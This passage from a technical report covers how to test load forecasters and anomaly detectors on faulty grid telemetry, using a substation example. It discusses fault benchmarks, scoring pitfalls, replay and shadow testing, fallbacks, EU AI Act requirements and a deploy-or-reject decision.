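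Another problem with the regime-transition mode is that the input imitates a real change in the system, but the target remains what would have happened without the change. Suppose crews move 10 MW of load to a substation that was carrying 40 MW. A good forecaster should soon predict 50 MW, but the test would count 40 MW as correct. The test makes sense if faulty meters make it look as though the system has changed. It can't measure how well a model adapts to a real change, and it gives better scores to models that don't adapt.

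The faulted inputs may also be too extreme to reach a model in practice. The naive forecaster, which repeats the last value, had a mean squared error of 1.2 on clean data and about 130 on faulted data. If the data is standardised, as the clean errors suggest, the root-mean-square error on faulted data was about 11 standard deviations. For a substation with an average load of 40 MW, a standard deviation of 8 MW and a rating of 60 MW, that would be an error of about 90 MW, well above the rating.

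A simple range check would reject such a reading, but it would catch fewer of the mildest faults, for which the naive forecaster's typical error was about 3.5 standard deviations. The published test includes no range check, so it measures the errors of models without the protection that many live systems have. Repeating the test with the live cleaning software would show how many of the 884 failures remain. The result would also depend on how the software fills the gaps left by rejected readings.

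### Why two recurrent networks barely moved

In TS-Fault, the errors of the two recurrent networks rose only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78 for LSTM and from 0.68 to 0.78 for GRU, while most other models had errors above 20. Zhao and colleagues think a recurrent network dilutes a fault by blending each new reading into its memory of earlier ones.

Another possibility is that these networks respond weakly to any extreme input. A standard GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1. A standard LSTM's memory can exceed that range, but the network squeezes the values back into that range before using them for the forecast. In both designs, even an enormous reading can therefore change the forecast only by a limited amount. That would protect against absurd readings but could make the networks too slow to follow a genuine surge. Their errors on clean data fit this explanation, since always forecasting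 the average would give an error near 1 on standardised data, and the most accurate model reached 0.45. Short training, at most ten passes through the data, may have contributed.

SensorFault-Bench provides some evidence that the advantage is real. On the Beijing data, GRU had the lowest error both on clean data and during faults, so it was using its input. A tester could check whether a network is robust or just insensitive by replaying recorded surges with their true targets. The network is robust if its forecasts follow the real surges but not the false ones, and insensitive if they lag behind both.

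### Pretrained forecasters under faults

Pretraining did not make forecasters robust in either benchmark, but the damage looks very different in the two. In TS-Fault, the pretrained models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest average ratios, at 555, 513 and 366, compared with 106 for the naive forecaster. The gap in absolute error was much smaller, with TimesFM averaging 163 during faults and the naive forecaster 130.

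The study describes pretrained models as highly accurate on clean data, but this applies mainly to TimesFM, which ranked second of 21, while Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. The study also notes that pretraining data often overlaps with public test data. If a model was trained on the test series, its error on clean data will be too low and its ratio too high.

In SensorFault-Bench, Chronos-2 had worst ratios between 1.16 and 1.91, because the faults were much milder. It had the second-lowest ratio on the Beijing and wind data, but its clean error there was about the same as or slightly worse than that of repeating the last value, so the low ratios count little in its favour. On the transformer and traffic data it had the highest ratio of all seven models, and stuck sensors did the most damage. The earlier missing-data test, in which Chronos-2 lost the least accuracy, compared it only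 with other pretrained models.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, found a possible cause without injecting faults. They generated artificial series, changed one property at a time and compared it with the same property in the forecasts of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Both models tended to overestimate persistence, or how strongly each value resembles the one before. Both also failed suddenly on series whose trend reversed at regular intervals. A model that overestimates persistence might easily treat a stuck reading as normal, although nobody has tested that link directly.

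Both benchmarks tested the pretrained models without further training, while most of the competing models had been trained on each dataset. The results therefore don't show how a pretrained model would perform after further training on a utility's own data, including the faults in that data.

### Breaking results down by site, equipment and season

An average can also hide a model's poor performance on one group of sites, often the group with the least training data. Jain gives the hypothetical example of an anomaly detector that is 94 percent accurate across a country, but 97 percent at dense urban sites and 61 percent at rural sites with sparse telemetry. These figures are consistent if rural sites provide one twelfth of the test cases.

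Jain's procedure has five steps:

1. Build a test set that includes every type of site, generation of hardware and level of traffic.
2. Save each prediction with its outcome, error and full set of inputs.
3. Recalculate performance for each group.
4. Look for clusters of similar errors, which may share a cause such as a configuration mistake.
5. For each cluster, decide whether to fix it, accept and document it, or exclude those cases from the model's use.

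Grouping by season can reverse a comparison if the models ran at different times. Suppose a utility compares a new forecaster's results, mostly from summer, with an old one's results, mostly from winter:

| Forecaster | Summer error | Winter error | Share of windows in summer | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 0.5 MW | 1.5 MW | 80% | 0.70 MW |
| Old | 0.4 MW | 1.3 MW | 20% | 1.12 MW |

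The old forecaster is better in both seasons but looks much worse overall. Testing both forecasters on the same windows avoids this. If that is impossible, the tester can weight the seasons equally for both, which gives errors of 1.0 MW for the new forecaster and 0.85 MW for the old one.

When a model is scored on recorded faults, its error may be larger at rural sites only because outages there last longer. Injecting the same outage at every site shows whether the model itself is weaker at the rural ones. Scores on the recorded outages still indicate what users will experience.

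Dividing the results into too many groups will produce false discoveries. Five types of site, three generations of meter and four seasons make 60 groups. A tester who flags every group whose result would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time will flag about three, even if the model is equally good in all of them. The groups would also contain few outages. Twenty substations that each have 4.5 multi-circuit outages a year would supply an average of only 1.5 per group a year. It is better to begin by grouping results by one factor at a time, give the number of independent episodes beside each error, and check any surprising weakness on later data.

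### Scoring anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors need different scores because their output is an alarm. Precision and recall are the usual basis, often combined into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A common adjustment, called point adjustment, can make this score almost meaningless. If a detector flags any reading within a labelled fault, the scoring program counts every reading in that fault as detected, on the grounds that one alarm is enough to alert an operator. A long fault therefore gives even a random detector many chances to get credit for the whole fault.

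Suppose a record has 10,000 readings, including five faults of 100 readings each, and a detector flags 3 percent of all readings at random. The chance that it flags at least one reading in a given fault is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95 percent. The expected counts give these scores:

| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each reading counts separately | 5% | 3% | 0.04 |
| Point adjustment | 63% | 95% | 0.76 |

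Point adjustment also does not penalize late detection. A detector that raises its only alarm in the last minute of a ten-hour fault gets the same credit as one that raises it in the first minute.

Counting each reading separately gives long faults too much weight, because operators usually care about the number of faults found. If one fault lasts 600 minutes and nine others last ten minutes each, a detector that finds only the long one has a recall of 87 percent by minutes but 10 percent by faults.

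A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false flags when normal readings are very common. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of the substation's 57,600 daily readings produces 576 false flags a day. Software may merge neighbouring flags into one alarm, so the tester should apply the same merging rule before counting alarms.

Another common flaw is choosing the alarm threshold that scores best on the test data, because the live system won't have the labels needed to make that choice. The tester should set the threshold on earlier data, as Islam and Miranskyy did in their cloud tests, and keep it fixed.

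A more useful report gives the number of separate faults found in time to act, the delay before each alarm, and the number of false alarms per week. It should also compare the model with a random detector that raises the same number of alarms. At the substation, "in time" might mean within ten minutes. If the random detector finds four of five faults within that limit, finding all five is weak evidence that the model has skill.

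The tester should calculate these numbers separately for equipment faults with working sensors, equipment faults with damaged telemetry, and damaged telemetry alone. A detector might find nine of ten overheating transformers when every sensor works but only four of ten when the temperature readings are stuck. It might also raise an alarm for every stuck sensor on a healthy transformer.

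## Testing the whole system and deciding on deployment

A model's score describes one component, but a control room depends on a chain of them: the meters and links, the data checks, the gap filling, the model, the warning rule, the fallback, and the staff who read the warning. The fallback is the simpler rule, older model or human procedure that takes over when nobody trusts the model's output. The rest of the chain can make a weak model safe to use or cause a strong one to fail.

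Suppose a forecast does harm only if it is wrong by more than 3 MW and nobody notices:

unnoticed bad forecasts = bad forecasts × share that the checks miss

If one forecaster makes 20 bad forecasts a year and its checks catch 95 percent of them, one a year goes unnoticed. If a more accurate forecaster makes five a year but its checks catch only 40 percent, three go unnoticed.

In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of model monitoring. They argue that models fail when the systems around them stop matching the assumptions made in training, while most monitoring research covers only a model's inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a website's monitoring software reports a drop in visits from younger users. Engineers should wait if a marketing campaign aimed at older customers has skewed the traffic, retrain the model if a competitor's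 sale has changed how people behave, and repair the pipeline if a change in the data format has corrupted the input. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so a test of the whole chain should check whether staff receive enough information to choose the right response.

### Comparing features in training and in service

Training-service mismatch occurs when software calculates a model's inputs differently in training and in live use. In Jain's example, the training code calculates a five-minute average of network use from cleaned data without gaps, while the live code treats missing samples differently and closes each window a few seconds early. Accuracy falls, but no error message appears. Jain calls such mismatches the most common reason that models do well in tests but not after deployment, but gives no counts.

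The best remedy is to use the same code in both places. Where that is impossible, Jain recommends calculating the features for a sample of cases both ways and checking that they agree within a tolerance. A third calculation, from the final archive, helps to find the cause of a difference. For the substation's average total load over five minutes, the results might be:

| Live service | Training code, readings that had arrived | Training code, final archive | Cause of the difference |
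| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47.98 MW | 48.00 MW | 48.00 MW | live window leaves out the latest reading |
| 56.0 MW | 56.0 MW | 57.3 MW | ten circuits' readings were late |
| 41.6 MW | 52.0 MW | 52.0 MW | live code counted one missing minute as zero |

Differences between the first and second columns come from the code, and differences between the second and third come from late or corrected data.

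Random sampling could easily miss the false zero in the last row. If it affects 1 percent of windows, a random sample of 100 windows has a 37 percent chance of containing no affected windows. The tester should deliberately include windows with gaps, restarts and clock changes, and report the largest difference as well as the average. The tolerance should depend on how much a difference changes the forecast. If changing a feature by 0.05 MW barely changes the forecast, smaller differences do not matter.

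### Replaying recorded incidents

Replay is the cheapest stage and poses no risk to operations as long as its warnings can't reach the live control room. It can show whether the whole chain would have warned staff in time. Operators can take part by watching an old incident at its original speed without knowing how it ended. If they take 25 minutes to decide and 30 minutes to move load, a warning 45 minutes ahead is too late, even though a scoring program would count it as correct.

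Replay also provides a check on the simulated faults. Suppose five forecasters have these average errors:

| Forecaster | Simulated outages | Recorded outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 MW | 1.3 MW |
| 2 | 0.8 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 3 | 0.9 MW | 1.5 MW |
| 4 | 1.1 MW | 2.4 MW |
| 5 | 1.2 MW | 2.1 MW |

Two neighbouring pairs change places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. With only five forecasters, chance alone would produce 0.8 or more about once in 15 times. The error added by trusting the simulation is a more useful measure. An owner who chose forecaster 1 because of the simulation would have an error in recorded outages only 0.1 MW above the best forecaster's.

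The simulation understates the size of the errors, by almost half for most of the forecasters. To find out why, the tester can copy each recorded outage onto an undisturbed day with a similar load, silencing the same circuits for the same length of time. If the errors are still smaller than in the original outage, the simulation leaves something out, such as late readings from the circuits that kept reporting. When the forecasters rank very differently in the simulation and in the recorded outages, the recorded outages deserve more weight, but a dozen of them may be too few to settle the order.

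### A bench with real equipment

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real meters, a gateway and the forecasting server to a simulator that supplies the electrical signals. This can show whether the gateway drops a status flag, what a meter sends after a restart, and whether the server can keep up.

After the substation's eight-hour outage, for example, the link could clear the backlog of 19,200 readings in 53 minutes, but if the forecasting server can process only 300 readings a minute, clearing it will take 74 minutes. A replay on a faster computer would not show the extra delay.

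*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) makes the same point about software that detects attacks on small connected devices. Testing on several datasets can expose some weaknesses, but it can't replace tests on the limited hardware that will run the detector. Tolay lists what to measure there, including memory use, the time from detection to action, and whether the system can reliably undo an action. The paper is a proposal without measurements, so it doesn't show how often such tests find problems.

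The main danger of a test bench is poor isolation, because an invented reading could reach the real control room. A bench also usually has just a few new, well-calibrated meters, so tests on it may miss faults that come from aging or from having many devices.

### Shadow running

Shadow running means running a model on live data without letting its output affect operations. It exposes the model to unannounced changes in the feed and is the best way to count false warnings and needless switches to the fallback. The shadow system still uses processor time and bandwidth, so it should have its own limits on both. Operators should not see its forecasts, because they may act on them.

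Three months is long enough to measure frequent events but not rare ones. The substation has 4.5 outages a year that stop several circuits from reporting, so there is about a one in three chance that three months will contain none. A winter trial would also miss the hot afternoons when warnings matter most. Even for more frequent events, the estimated rate is rough. Six needless switches to the fallback in three months are compatible with a true rate of 0.7 to 4.4 a month.

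### Deliberate faults and gradual release

Testers can introduce a fault into a limited part of the live system to check whether an alarm reaches the person on duty and whether that person knows what to do. At the substation, they could block ten circuits' readings from reaching the forecaster while the control room still receives them. The safest time is a mild day with a load of about 40 MW. A real fault could still occur during the test, so the block should end automatically after ten minutes, and the control room should be able to end it sooner. Tolay proposes similar safeguards for automatic responses to attacks, with time limits, a way to reverse each action, and stricter rules for critical devices.

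A test at 40 MW would not normally produce an overload warning. The tester can set up a second warning at 38 MW, clearly labelled as a test, to check the rest of the chain.

Gradual release limits the harm from problems that earlier stages missed. Suppose a utility has 20 similar substations, each with one multi-circuit outage every three months, and the new system fails in 20 percent of these outages. If the outages are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in three months is about 36 percent with two substations and about 99 percent with all 20. Three months without a failure at two substations is therefore weak evidence that the system is reliable, and the utility should keep the old forecaster ready after expanding. It should also decide in advance which events will make it switch back.

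### When warnings change the data

A model that influences operations changes the data it will later be trained on. Suppose the forecaster correctly predicts a load of 58 MW on a hot afternoon and issues a warning. Staff respond by moving 4 MW to a neighbouring substation, so the load reaches only 54 MW. A scoring program will record an error of 4 MW and a false warning.

Retraining on such afternoons would make the forecaster worse. It would forecast 54 MW in these conditions and stop giving warnings, so staff would not move load, and the load would reach 58 MW. If staff had moved load on only half the afternoons in the training data, the forecast would be about 56 MW, still below the 57 MW warning level.

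Replay cannot show this effect, because the recorded loads already reflect how staff responded to the old forecaster. If the new forecaster gives a warning on a day when the old one didn't, the record doesn't show how staff would have responded. The tester needs a simulation in which warnings affect the loads. For example, staff might move 4 MW after 80 percent of warnings, and the forecaster would retrain on the resulting loads. If missed warnings become more common over several rounds of retraining, the updating rule is unsafe.

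One remedy is to log each transfer and add it back to the target:

load without the transfer = measured load + load moved away

Here, that gives 54 + 4 = 58 MW. Another option is to leave some comparable substations on the old forecaster during the gradual release, so that the new one does not influence their loads.

In phone networks, a model's forecasts can affect its later training data more directly. Mehrnia and colleagues describe networks that respond to a forecast of slow connections by changing an antenna's tilt, or the signal level at which phones move to another cell, before congestion begins. If the congestion never comes, either the forecast was wrong or the response worked. The measurements then become training data. The survey recommends keeping prediction separate from control, partly so that engineers can check the forecasts separately from the network's responses.

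### Testing the fallback

The substation's fallback might take the transformer meter's latest reading and add the usual change in load over the next hour at that time of day. This fallback needs at least four tests.

The tester should check that the fallback starts when faults exceed the forecaster's permitted range. The most informative faults are just outside that range, such as three silent circuits when the contract allows two, or a reading that is six minutes late when the limit is five. The tester should also include faults just inside the range, which should not start the fallback.

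If the forecaster's average error is 0.5 MW and the fallback's is 1.2 MW, using the fallback needlessly 10 percent of the time raises the overall error only to 0.57 MW. Needless switches may affect staff more than they affect accuracy. Leest and colleagues found reports of badly chosen thresholds that produced too many alerts, and people who see frequent false alerts may ignore a real one.

Testing the whole system includes checking whether the fallback depends on the same data that failed. If the forecaster's data and the fallback's data are each unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently, both will be unavailable for about 53 minutes a year. If both pass through one gateway that is down 0.5 percent of the time, both will be unavailable for at least about 44 hours a year.

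A shared meter can cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the transformer meter sticks at 53 MW while the circuits correctly add up to 57.5 MW. The data check detects the disagreement and switches from a working forecaster to the fallback, which uses the stuck meter and gives no warning. The check therefore has to establish which source is wrong, for example by looking for a meter whose value has stopped changing.

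The tester should measure recovery time from the repair of the link until the error has stayed below 1 MW for half an hour. The forecaster's input covers 60 minutes, so a gap stays in it for an hour after the link returns unless the stored readings fill it. Switching back as soon as the link works would therefore be too early. An unstable link needs a separate test. If it repeatedly works for five minutes and then fails for five, a poorly designed rule could switch up to 12 times an hour, changing the forecast each time.

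When the fallback is a person, testing it means running a drill. Staff who have relied on a forecasting model for two years may no longer be quick at estimating the load themselves, and new staff may never have done it.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the most detailed legal text on robustness, but its requirements for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

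A system already in use before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not address whether retraining on new data counts. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald of the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

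The same summary gives three conditions that an AI system in infrastructure must meet to count as high-risk. It must be a safety component, it must help to run certain services (digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity), and its user must be an officially designated "critical entity". Many telemetry models will fail the first condition. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists examples from the draft guidelines:

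| Use | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | yes |
| Measuring pressure in a water system | yes |
| Forecasting energy demand | no |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | no |
| Predicting the load on a digital network | no |

The substation's forecaster would probably not be high-risk, because it forecasts demand and gives precautionary warnings. That classification does not show that its failures are harmless. The Commission also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances, though it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability. The argument for excluding outage warnings is that the grid can operate safely without them, but this argument becomes weaker if staff come to depend on them. The consultation on the draft closed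 in June, before the July regulation changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and how they measured it, and make it "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They may use backup and fail-safe plans to do this. If a system continues to learn in service, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

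Article 15 does not specify which faults to test, how severe they should be, how many independent episodes are enough or how much the error may rise. It also does not explicitly require providers to declare accuracy during faults as well as on clean data. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. The feedback requirement covers only systems that continue to learn, but how staff respond to a fixed model can also distort the data used to train its successor.

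Standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has been published, and it covers quality management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft that is not specific to any sector. That standard is therefore unlikely to specify how long a test should withhold data from a substation's meters.

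On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work. Its *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes among the risks. According to a summary in NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*, the principles include continuous testing, oversight and adding AI to incident response plans. The agencies encourage infrastructure owners to follow the principles but do not require it, and the principles do not specify fault severities or pass marks.

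Sector-specific rules concern data and continuity of service more than models. NERC's standard TOP-010-1(i), which took effect in 2018, requires US transmission operators to have criteria for the quality of real-time data and to show that quality to control-room staff. They also need a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software fails. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers energy and telecom companies, requires backups and plans for keeping services running. Neither specifies how to test a machine-learning model on damaged telemetry.

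### An acceptance table for the substation

The owner therefore has to set the limits, and should do so before anyone sees the results. A table for the substation, with invented results, might look like this:

| Test | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 monthly periods without injected faults | average error below 1 MW in every month | worst month 0.8 MW |
| Two circuits silent for an hour, load above 50 MW | average error below 1 MW | 0.7 MW |
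| Replay of nine multi-circuit outages | no missed warnings | none missed, but a warning was due in only three |
| Ten circuits silent, or readings more than five minutes late | fallback starts within two minutes in every run | 60 of 60 runs |
| Gateway fails | output marked unavailable within two minutes | one minute |
| Link returns after eight hours | error below 1 MW within two hours | 95 minutes |
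| Crews move 9 MW here from a neighbouring substation | error below 1 MW within 90 minutes | **four hours** |
| 1,000 windows calculated in training and in service | no unexplained difference above 0.05 MW | none |
| Three months of shadow running | at most two needless fallbacks a month | four in three months |
| Hours above 57 MW in which the forecaster may run | at least 90 percent | 47 of 50 hours |

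The owner should be a named person who can take the forecaster out of service, such as the control-room manager, and preferably not someone from the team that built it. The approval might expire on 30 April 2027, so that a review takes place before the hot afternoons return. Jain also recommends a named owner, a review date and a list of the systems the model depends on, and warns that a model without a plan for retiring it becomes a lasting liability.

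### Deploy, restrict or reject

The owner should deploy the forecaster without further restrictions if it meets every limit across its intended use. Here it misses one limit because it takes four hours to adapt when crews move a large load.

Deployment with restrictions is reasonable if the live software can detect the condition in which the model fails, the fallback works in that condition, and the model remains available when people need it. The forecaster meets these requirements. The software can detect a transfer from switch positions, and the fallback's transformer meter includes the new load immediately. Transfers occur about four times a year, mostly in spring, so using the fallback for a day after each one would make the model unavailable for few of the hours above 57 MW. The fallback is less accurate, so it needs a lower warning level. If its errors have a standard deviation of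 1.5 MW, that level is 54.0 MW under the costs assumed earlier for missed and false warnings.

The owner should reject the forecaster if it fails in ordinary operation or in a condition that the software can't detect. An error of 4 MW is manageable after a logged transfer, but not when it comes from a wrongly scaled meter that no check can find. The owner should also reject the forecaster if the restrictions exclude too many of the important hours. If it could run in only 20 of the 50 hours above 57 MW, the control room would depend mainly on the fallback, so the owner would do better to improve the fallback.

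After seeing the result, the owner should raise the 90-minute limit to four hours only if the original limit was too strict. The owner should then record the reason for the change and run the test again on transfers that the team has not yet seen.

Some changes invalidate the approval before it expires:

| Change | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Scheduled retraining | short test on a fixed set of clean and faulty windows, and comparison with the live model |
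| New meter firmware, or a new circuit | feature comparison and the tests that involve the affected meters |
| New type of model, gap-filling rule, gateway or warning level | full test |
| Missed warning, or load outside the tested range | switch to the fallback until the owner has reviewed the case |

Companies that frequently update models have to automate the short test. In 2024, Meta described software that checks each new version of its advertising models on held-out data before the version can serve users. The company credits this check with reducing the number of corrupted versions by 74 percent in two years. It uses separate software to block abnormal features, because a sound model can still receive bad inputs.

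In *CTML*, Ahmed (2026) proposes a similar system that tests each retrained model against the live one and can return to an earlier version if problems appear later. The evidence is weaker, since the case study used 10,000 synthetic readings from imaginary industrial equipment. The system's robustness tests include random noise and small adversarial changes, so a substation's owner would have to add tests for silent circuits, late readings and stuck meters.
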